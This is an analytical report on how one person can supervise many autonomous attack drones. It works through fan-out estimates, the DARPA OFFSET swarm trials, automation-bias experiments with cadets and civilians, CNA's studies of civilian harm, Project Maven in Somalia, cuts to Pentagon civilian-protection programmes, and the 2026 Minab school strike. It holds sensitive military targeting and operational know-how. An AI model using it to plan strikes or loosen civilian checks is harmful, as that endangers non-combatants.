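Most Ukrainian attack drones still need their own pilot, but a lieutenant in a mosaic force might have twenty drones and no pilots. Nobody can steer twenty drones at once, so the lieutenant's job is what engineers call supervisory control. The machines steer themselves, while the supervisor divides attention among them, answers their requests and deals with problems they cannot solve. Near the port town, seventeen drones might fly on without help while one needs permission to change its route, another loses its camera and a third detects movement beside the radar.

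### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* introduced fan-out, an estimate of how many machines one person can handle. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a machine can work usefully without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to give it new instructions.

machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

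Suppose a drone can work alone for 270 seconds (its "neglect time") and then needs 30 seconds of attention. It takes up 30 of every 300 seconds, or a tenth of the operator's time, so one person can handle 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10 drones. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use a machine's "activity time" instead of its neglect time. If activity time covers the whole 300 seconds, dividing it by 30 also gives 10.

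If the operator must also spend 60 seconds checking the area for civilians, each interaction takes 90 seconds, and the number of drones falls to 270 ÷ 90 + 1 = 4. A force that wanted to keep ten drones in the air would then need three supervisors instead of one. Or it could build drones that work alone for 810 seconds instead of 270. One supervisor could then handle ten again, but each drone would go unwatched for three times as long.

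The estimate leaves out the time an operator needs to understand a scene again after looking at something else. The table adds an invented 15 seconds for this.

| What each interaction includes | Interaction time | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 30 seconds | 10 |
| Instructions and regaining the scene | 45 seconds | 7 |
| Instructions and a civilian check | 90 seconds | 4 |
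| All of these | 105 seconds | 3 |

The formula also does not account for simultaneous alarms. Ten drones would take up all of the operator's time, and the operator could keep up only if each drone needed help just as the operator finished with another. If three need help at the same moment, the last must wait 60 seconds, or three minutes if every interaction includes a civilian check. The timing will vary even without a crisis, and under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, each of the ten drones would wait about a minute on average for its 30 seconds of attention.

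Neglect time depends on more than the machine itself. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, relate the operator's free time to both the robot's autonomy and the design of the interface. The surroundings matter too. A drone crossing open water can probably go without attention for longer than one above a busy street.

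An operator can avoid these limits by commanding groups. According to *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of earlier research, workload can stay constant as a swarm grows if the operator does not control its members individually. For example, one order might send ten drones to search a street.

One order can direct many drones, but checking for civilians takes time at each target. If ten drones are about to strike ten different places, a lieutenant can give the order in 30 seconds but would need ten minutes to spend 60 seconds checking each place.

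### The OFFSET swarm trials

DARPA tested group commands in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which began in 2017 and held six field experiments. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last one, held at a mock town on an Army base in Tennessee. Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, together brought more than 300 small ground robots and drones.

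Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They measured the workload of two people who usually took turns commanding the Raytheon team's swarm. The commander wore a virtual reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a prepared play and adjusts it. A play might be "survey this building", and software could choose the vehicles to carry it out. The commander could also launch dozens of vehicles at once from a mission plan the team had written in advance.

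One person could not have attended to 100 vehicles individually. If the person spent 30 seconds on each, every vehicle would have had to work alone for almost 50 minutes between turns, and the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm used the available readings to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. About 3 percent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) showed overload. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds.

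That spell came on a windy day when the radio network kept failing. The commander had only 30 vehicles, all simulated, and was struggling to get the system to accept orders. The previous day, the team had tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible for visitors, and 16 percent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The highest came while the commander was trying to work out which drones were stuck above the launch area, and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been lost to a simulated attack. In these trials, sorting out problems seems to have been harder than supervising many vehicles that were behaving as expected.

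In the laboratory study *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers directed a group of robots. Their heart rate and skin response rose when something they needed was missing and they had to send robots to find an alternative. Both measures stayed fairly stable when the robots could carry out a task immediately.

One OFFSET commander felt "red lined" when he or she could not trust the software to choose vehicles. It might pick real drones as well as simulated ones, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew nearby. The commander therefore had to select the simulated drones by hand, which was the kind of vehicle-by-vehicle work that group commands were supposed to remove.

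The "Yes!" also needs some qualification. On the main days of data collection, the team had 81 to 93 physical vehicles and simulated the rest. On the windy day, one commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out tasks at once, but all of them were simulated. Two commanders shared the 190 vehicles available in the final session. Other people changed batteries, watched for accidents and relayed messages.

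Both commanders were developers who had worked on the system since 2017, so a newly trained lieutenant might find the job harder. The workload figure may also be too low. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. One commander considered vision the largest part of the workload.

The trials provide even less evidence about protecting civilians. Printed markers, which the vehicles' cameras could read easily, represented both enemies and non-combatants. A machine that can read a marker may not recognise a frightened person in a doorway. A low workload score also does not show that the commander noticed either the marker or the person.

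### Losing track of what is happening

An operator can also have too little to do. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), another survey, reports that people perform worse when their workload is very low or very high. Someone who watches an uneventful screen for an hour becomes less alert, which psychologists call a decline in vigilance. When a machine needs help, that person may be slow to notice or may no longer know enough to step in. The survey calls this the "out-of-the-loop" problem.

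OFFSET did not test this, because none of its workload estimates fell low enough to count as underload. A real supervisor might wait much longer for something to happen. But even a busy two-hour session was tiring. On the day of the visitors, the commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100.

A supervisor also needs situational awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Suppose the lieutenant looks at the road below the radar at 03:25, spends ten minutes on a jammed drone across the harbour, and then returns. The drones are all where the plan put them, but the delayed ferry docked at 03:30, so the lieutenant is wrong to think the road is still empty. The commander in OFFSET had similar difficulty telling finished drones from disabled ones, although the machines were at least supposed to report their condition.

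Mosaic warfare could make this harder by changing who supervises a drone during a mission. The OFFSET commanders knew the plan and usually followed the operation from the start. Under context-centric C3, the lieutenant might suddenly take over six drones because their previous commander had lost radio contact. Hepworth and colleagues mention that a team leader might also die, leaving others to carry on. Either way, the new supervisor would have to learn what the drones were doing while still overseeing the original group.

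### Accepting bad advice

Much of a supervisor's work is judging what software recommends. Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alert appeared, for example by assuming that a street is empty because the software has not marked anyone there.

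Two accidents in 2003 show why militaries worry about automation bias. Faults in the Patriot air defence system's tracking and identification contributed to both accidents, which killed three people in total. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe a mixture of human and machine failures, made worse by an organisation that relied on the automatic settings by default. The accidents involved serving personnel in combat, but nobody can rerun them with a more sceptical crew to measure how much the bias mattered.

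Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

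People who knew a little about AI changed their answers most often after receiving AI advice. The predicted rate was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

Changing an answer was sometimes the right decision, so these percentages are not error rates. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they may have had good reason to take advice. Still, the pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people more willing to follow its advice without making them better at judging it.

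*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Apart from the practice scores, the results below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft for themselves.

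| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted for differences between the groups) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

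The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. They were also much better at the task, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, knowledge of AI and trust in it. They think military education may have helped, but acknowledge they have not proved it. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the civilians had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

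The cadets were also more willing to change their answers when the researchers described the source as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, which it would be in a real unit if the description were true. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" source was wrong just as often as the other one, so a supplier's exaggerated claims could mislead an officer with the same habit.

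Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But its subjects were cadets, not experienced officers, and sorting pictures of aircraft is very different from supervising a strike. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, whereas nearly all of the best program's plans in the Air Force's third planning trial were viable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently very accurate. A supervisor who has approved many good plans in a row may therefore be less prepared for a bad one than a cadet who has just seen several mistakes.

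### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

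Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row of the table that both cadets and civilians were far more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. That row is poor evidence of distrust, because the figures appear to count people as rejecting right advice even when they had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 of the easier rounds, and an AI advised them in about 44 percent of all rounds, which suggests roughly 520 easier rounds with AI advice. The percentages use 516 rounds, so the researchers do not seem to have removed those in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

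### Making people check

Devitt, in a chapter on responsibility for civilian harm, points out that when software misidentifies an object, its operator has the extra job of noticing the mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective interfaces encourage people to question the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

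The aircraft experiments included a safeguard of this kind, since participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst using Maven usually sees the box that the computer-vision model has drawn around an object before making a judgement. A program could hide its label until the analyst had recorded a judgement, but this would slow the analyst down and might be impractical when a missile is already on its way.

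Independent checks would also reduce how many machines one person could supervise. If each check took 60 seconds, the lieutenant could handle four drones by the earlier estimate. If the lieutenant kept ten and made every check in full, it would take 15 minutes to get round them all, and each drone would spend nine of those minutes waiting for attention.

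## Why civilians can be missing from the operator's view

Even with a full minute for every target, the lieutenant can check only what the sensors and records show, and people can be close to the radar without appearing in either.

Devitt warns that networked weapons and the people who oversee them "may see only the military objectives" and miss the effects of an attack on people and culture. The warning does not come from a study of a working network, and Devitt accepts that AI could also make civilians easier to protect. Devitt calls the missed effects "proportionate", which seems to refer to the law of war's rule on proportionality. That rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and commanders can't apply it properly to civilians they don't know about.

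### What went wrong in 2,000 incidents

The best evidence on how forces overlook civilians comes from CNA, whose analysts have spent years reconstructing air strikes and checkpoint shootings. Its 2023 brief, *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, draws on more than 2,000 incidents over 20 years. The analysts identified twelve pathways to harm, and every incident followed at least one.

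*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) divides the causes of civilian harm into two groups. In misidentification, forces attack civilians they mistake for a military target. In collateral damage, they attack a real target and harm civilians nearby. The table lists the main types within each group, with a simple example.

| Family | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
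| Misidentification | Civilians look or behave like a threat | A driver misses a warning signal and keeps approaching a checkpoint |
| Misidentification | Forces attach correct information to the wrong people | A drone loses a fighter's van and starts following a similar one |
| Collateral damage | Commanders expect the harm and accept it | Planners know that a family lives beside the target |
| Collateral damage | Nobody knows that civilians are there | A family is hiding in a building that looks empty |
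| Collateral damage | Civilians arrive around the time of the attack | A car drives into the target area |
| Collateral damage | The weapon has an unexpected effect | It misses, or sets off explosives stored nearby |

In about half the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, forces had mistaken civilians for combatants. American and allied forces had assumed that they were harming bystanders near real targets, and incidents rose despite the precautions they took between 2006 and 2008. After CNA's analysts began studying incidents there in 2009, commanders changed the rules for air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year. CNA is judging its own advice, but harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it, so a drop in the number of operations would not explain the whole improvement.

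When an operator misidentifies civilians, unlike in the problem Devitt describes, the operator sees the people but mistakes them for the military objective. In the earlier scoring example, a plan that killed them would lose no points for civilian casualties and would count as a success.

Both kinds of mistake seem to have contributed to a strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021. An American drone hit a car that the military believed was carrying a suicide bomber. The driver was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including children. The car had reportedly stopped at the aid organisation's office that day. Lewis and Ilachinski explain that American analysts counted visits to suspected enemy locations as evidence against a driver, but had no equivalent process for places that suggested a driver was harmless. This resembles what Devitt fears, although the gap was in a procedure that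 people followed.

CNA supports Devitt's core worry in more general terms. It calls the civilian environment "a blind spot for targeting" and found that most incidents involved some gap in what forces knew about that environment. But many of these incidents happened before militaries had AI that could nominate targets, so the technology did not create the blind spot. A mosaic force might leave it unchanged, make it worse or help to fix it.

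The study is also a limited guide to future wars. It starts from incidents in which civilians were harmed, so it explains mistakes better than it predicts how often strikes will cause them. Most of the operations were against insurgents or terrorists, who often wore no uniform. In a war over Taiwan, forces might recognise a warship more easily but have far less time to check each target. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) examines that kind of war at the Pentagon's request.

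### Training data, sensors and the field of view

Devitt suggests that one cause could be how engineers divide their labelling time. If they spend most of it on weapons and little on protected objects, the software will be worse at finding the protected objects. This is a reasonable prediction about machine learning, but Devitt does not say that any military has trained its software this way.

Devitt also mentions that engineers have much less data on military objects than on everyday ones such as dogs and cats. A program might therefore recognise a person or a bus more easily than a missile launcher. A clinic is harder to recognise because it can look like any other building from above. Labelling more pictures of buildings would help only if the pictures showed a difference between a clinic and an office.

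Software can also detect an object without revealing who is inside it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. Barakat lost his right arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the software's detection of the vehicle led to the deaths of two civilians.

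The evidence about sensors is better. CNA reports that modern battlefield sensors are tuned to infrared, which shows differences in heat. This helps an operator find a warm engine at night, but a red cross painted on a roof may not stand out. Lewis and Ilachinski list this among the reasons operators fail to recognise hospitals, though they don't say how many attacks it explains.

The strongest evidence concerns the field of view. Drone operators often zoom in just before they fire, so they may not notice a person or car approaching from outside the picture. Lewis and Ilachinski call such arrivals one of the leading causes of civilian harm in recent American operations. In those cases, operators noticed too late to abort the attack or steer the weapon somewhere safer. Forces in Afghanistan responded by switching to a wider view before deciding to fire.

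A mosaic force could watch for civilians better than a single aircraft, because one drone could stay zoomed in on the radar while another watched the road. But somebody would have to give the second drone that job. If the planning software isn't scored on watching for civilians, it may send the drone to help with another attack.

### Why a collateral damage estimate expires

Before a planned strike, staff usually prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects. They choose a weapon and mark out the area where it could kill or injure people. They use maps and images to find the homes, workplaces and other civilian buildings in that area, and estimate how many people will be there at the planned time. If the expected harm is too high, they can consider a smaller weapon or a different hour, or refer the decision to a more senior commander.

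In a simplified version, the calculation for each place is:

expected casualties = people present × chance that each is killed or injured

With invented numbers, the six casualties that planners expected from the large missile in the radar example could come from this table.

| Place | People expected at 04:00 | Chance of death or injury | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses below the hill | 16 | 25% | 4 |
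| Dock workers' shed | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Road | 0 | 20% | 0 |

The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers of people are hard to know. When the delayed ferry docks and forty passengers start up the road, the last row becomes 40 × 20% = 8, and the total rises from 6 to 14, even though the weapon and target haven't changed. A commander looking at the old estimate would still see 6.

Lewis and Ilachinski report that days or weeks may pass between an estimate and an attack. In 2022 they found no standard process or tool for checking whether anything important had changed in that time. The estimates also used a standard statistical model, even though war disrupts people's routines. Residents may flee, but investigators have confirmed cases of families hiding in buildings amid heavy fighting. Militaries were not using the results of strikes to correct the model, so the same error could recur.

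An estimate of civilian harm can become outdated within minutes as people move. In Afghanistan, aircraft sometimes attacked a target again because the first strike had failed. Rescuers had arrived by then, and some were harmed because the estimate for the second strike was inadequate. Attacks on targets that appear suddenly carry a similar risk because staff have little time to prepare an estimate.

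An up-to-date record is of little use if it doesn't reach the person planning the strike. Aid organisations tell militaries where they work so that forces can avoid attacking them, but CNA found that the procedures for this varied between war zones and used incompatible systems. Reports arrived late or contained duplicates. CNA cites the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as showing the need for a better process.

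In 2023 the US Agency for International Development was leading work on a shared system for such reports. Aid groups would use it to list hospitals, water plants and heritage sites in a standard format that military systems could import directly. This would supply the information about civilians that translation software such as STITCHES cannot create.

Under a recent change in US guidance, forces are to presume that people and objects are civilian until they have information to the contrary. This makes good records more important, and Devitt points out that it also makes forces more dependent on data and automation. The presumption cannot protect civilians whose presence nobody has noticed.

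### Harm that one strike does not reveal

A commander might reasonably approve each of a hundred strikes, each expected to kill or injure two civilians, for a total of 200. If twenty lieutenants split those strikes among themselves and can't communicate, none of them will see that total.

The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt discusses, calls some civilian harm "systemic collateral damage". It results from rules, training and procedures, but militaries tend to explain each case as an accident or blame a few bad soldiers. Crawford argues that changing those rules could prevent much of it.

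In Iraq, American troops at checkpoints and in convoys fired on drivers who seemed threatening, and each shooting could look like an isolated misjudgement. After the military began counting, it found more than 500 civilian casualties from such incidents in the first half of 2005. New tactics then reduced the number significantly. In Afghanistan, CNA's analysts tracked the rate of civilian harm each month and, in January 2011, noticed it rising for several types of operation. Headquarters changed how it ran those operations, and the rate fell again.

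The analysts found one cause in artillery practice that is especially relevant to mosaic warfare, which concentrates on the enemy. Gunners aimed their first rounds beyond the target to avoid hitting friendly troops, then corrected back towards it. This made sense on an empty battlefield, but in a city the first rounds could land among civilians whom nobody had looked for.

Indirect harm is even harder to notice from a single strike. Suppose the port town gets its electricity from two substations, and either one can keep the water pumps running. One isolated cell of drones destroys the first because it powers the radar, and another destroys the second because it powers a command post. Each lieutenant expects the remaining substation to keep the pumps running, but the town loses its water.

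Lewis and Ilachinski write that militaries increasingly consider immediate damage to civilian buildings but often overlook the effects of losing power or water. Planners could mark essential infrastructure in advance and flag any attack near it, but this "does not tend to happen in practice". The incidents CNA studied are little help in measuring this problem, because the analysts' account of causes covers only direct harm and would exclude, for example, a patient who died after a hospital lost power.

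### Using AI to look for civilians

CNA's main answer to the worry is that software can search for civilians as well as targets. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend starting with four uses that address failures they found in real operations.

The first is an alert for people who enter the target area. Software similar to Maven's would monitor the edges of the scene while the operator concentrated on the radar, and warn the lieutenant about the ferry passengers on the road.

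A second program would compare the images used for a collateral damage estimate with the latest ones. If three extra cars were parked outside a supposedly empty building, it would flag the change so that staff could reconsider the estimate. Staff still would not know how many people were inside, but they would know the estimate might be wrong.

Another program would check whether a drone was still following the same vehicle. If a fighter's van passed behind a warehouse and a slightly different van came out, the operator would get a warning before firing at the wrong one.

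The last proposal is to recognise protective symbols such as the red cross and red crescent. The Australian military has tested this in field experiments. An enemy may misuse a symbol, or a marked building may have lost its protection, so the alert would prompt somebody to check whether the building is protected.

These proposals are a strong reply because each relies on software only for a narrow task that computer vision can plausibly perform, not for a general understanding of war. They would also work within a mosaic force, whose many sensors could provide the extra views.

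Many alerts may be false, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilians walk into the target area in 50 of 1,000 strikes. A program that detects 90 percent of these cases would catch 45 and miss five. If it also raised a false alarm in a tenth of the other 950 strikes, it would give 95 false alerts. Only about one alert in three would be correct, and a tired operator might start to ignore them. The program could still be worth having, because a false alarm usually just delays a strike, whereas failing to detect a family may lead to several deaths.

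The four uses would help less when civilians look or behave like a threat. In Kabul, an alert might have drawn attention to the people near the car, but it would not have shown that the driver was an aid worker. To recognize such civilians, Lewis and Ilachinski suggest using AI to build a fuller picture of civilian routines, including where aid workers go, but this is much harder than spotting a red cross.

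Lewis and Ilachinski used their own judgment to decide which AI methods could help with which problems, and they did not test the four programs in combat. They also doubt that militaries will build them. Forces bought precision weapons mainly to hit targets more effectively, and precision does not protect civilians whom the operator has mistaken for the enemy. Devitt cites their work and agrees that AI could help. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone will pay for the software and act on its warnings, and less about what it could detect.

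### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven gives some idea of what happened when a military used computer vision mainly to find targets. Its software reached an air base in Somalia in December 2017. In November 2026, Shabibi compared the two years on either side of that date, using records from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

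| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier average would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 reflect a higher average per strike. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. Only about nine of the earlier strikes, or one in seven, harmed civilians, so a difference of this size could have arisen by chance.

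American rules had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The White House would not confirm the change, but Donald Bolduc, the general who then led American special operations in Africa, said the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

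Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths without AI. The comparison is even harder because the looser rules began about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both the old and new rules.

A useful test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because, as Shabibi explains, the number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified. The figures do not show that AI caused the deaths. They also do not support the claim that it made strikes safer, though deaths might have risen even more without it.

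People could make the same kind of mistake, as one strike from the later period shows. In 2018 an American task force killed a woman and child in Somalia after mistaking them for an adult man, according to an investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center (2023). A Pentagon inquiry found that the force had followed standard procedures. The published summary does not mention AI.

Early versions of Maven were also inaccurate. Bot Mutiny, a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson, puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where engineers had gathered much of their first training footage, and they are weak evidence of how the software performs in 2026. Palantir told Shabibi and Airwars that Maven is critical to protecting civilians in war.

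Newer evidence from Somalia may be harder to get. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in 2025 US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

### The Pentagon's civilian-protection programme

The Pentagon had started to address many of these gaps in August 2022, when it published a plan with 133 actions for reducing and responding to civilian harm. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the plan called for staff to map where civilians were in real time before an attack. The plan also created specialist posts in the regional commands and revived training for red teams, which challenge planners' assumptions to prevent mistaken identification.

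Congress required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023 to give commands expert help. The Army began building a shared database of civilian harm, which could have revealed patterns like those analysts found in Iraq and Afghanistan.

In a May 2026 evaluation, the DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. Commands had already struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee in charge did not say which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024.

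In February 2025, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed closing the centre or cutting it sharply. The Army stopped paying for the database, which had been due to start operating that October, and commands lost or reassigned their specialists, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026. Allam describes the programme as over. The centre and the requirement for a civilian-casualty policy still exist in law.

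The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten to one. Officials from the Joint Staff and regional commands told the Inspector General that such cuts reduce what forces know about the battlefield and increase the risk of failed strikes and civilian casualties. The Joint Staff's leadership replied that the Pentagon was still meeting its legal duties, but the Inspector General said this reply offered no new evidence.

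Hegseth has made "lethality" a priority, and some officers may regard extra checks as an obstacle to it. But Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that senior officers wanted to keep the civilian-protection programme he cut, and that the Pentagon may partly restore it. In September, the United States missed a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, held by a group it had helped to found, according to Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

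The shrunken centre did use Maven to develop a tool close to what CNA had proposed. It gives commands a fuller picture of the civilian environment, and one defence official told The Intercept that this offered a "better layer of protection". The centre also built an AI assistant that cut the time to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise. That saves a small staff a lot of time, but it does not show that the assessments were accurate. The assistant also depends on people continuing to collect information about civilians.

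Outside groups now supply much of the information about harm after a strike. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a count that excludes its attacks on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives the official figures for three incidents in Yemen, which killed 5, 80 and 68 people and account for all 153 deaths. Airwars had referred all three incidents to the military.

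These referrals can correct the record and help planners learn, but they come too late to stop the strike that prompted them. The military also needs a way to receive them. When Airwars tried to report civilian casualties from the January 2026 attack on Venezuela, the responsible command had none, and the Pentagon sent Airwars to the centre with nine staff.

In May 2026, Cooper said that Central Command knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions it had used against Iran. He said it had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. Officials told The Intercept that the centre's remaining staff could not investigate the most serious ones, including the February strike on a school in Minab.

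## How a school in Minab stayed on a target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, occupied a building that had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guards' naval base next door. American forces attacked the base on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, and missiles also hit the school. An American intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed years earlier that the building was no longer military, but the database planners relied on still listed it as a target.

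The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars (2026), which counts at least 157 dead, all identified by name. Of these, 123 were children, none older than 13. The local prosecutor lowered the official Iranian figure from 168 to 156 in April after a detailed investigation, while some press reports give about 180. A United Nations fact-finding mission seems to have accepted the prosecutor's number. According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes. Of those, 22 were in another city, Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 in Minab.

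### Who knew, and where they recorded it

The table lists the steps that led to the strike and the kind of evidence for each.

| Step | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building is part of the naval base | Until 2013 or later | Satellite images and anonymous officials |
| A fence separates it from the base | Between 2013 and 2016 | Satellite images |
| An analyst notes the change | 2019 | Press report on what investigators found |
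| The note stays in a tool with no link to the target database | 2019 to 2026 | The same press report, and an anonymous source |
| Central Command receives a record that still says "military" | Before the strike | Anonymous officials describing a preliminary inquiry |
| Commanders bypass warnings to recheck old records | Before the strike | Three anonymous sources |
| Missiles hit the school | 28 February 2026 | Named witnesses, video, missile fragments and the UN mission |

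The United States has published no findings on any of these steps. The beginning and end of the sequence are fairly well established because outsiders could check them, but the middle depends on mostly anonymous sources.

Anyone with satellite images could have seen the separation. The New York Times (2026) found that the fence went up between 2013 and 2016. Workers also removed watchtowers near the building, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. A play area is visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had a website.

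The analyst's note is the most important step and one of the harder ones to confirm. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, using a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets. MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and government auditors criticised the system in 2020. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

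The Decoder also repeats a New York Times finding that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the fence and play area were already there. The age of the images would then only partly explain why the school stayed on the list. Someone would also have had to look at them without recognising a school, or trust the label without looking closely.

The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the agency's coding still marked the building as military when it reached Central Command, where officers worked out the coordinates for the missiles. In March, investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had newer information. Iran's navy had never been among the DIA's main concerns, which may be why nobody had updated the file. On the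 same day as the Times report, Reuters also reported the use of out-of-date intelligence, citing two anonymous sources of its own (Ali and Stewart, 2026, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). Those sources may have been describing the same inquiry, so the two reports are not necessarily independent.

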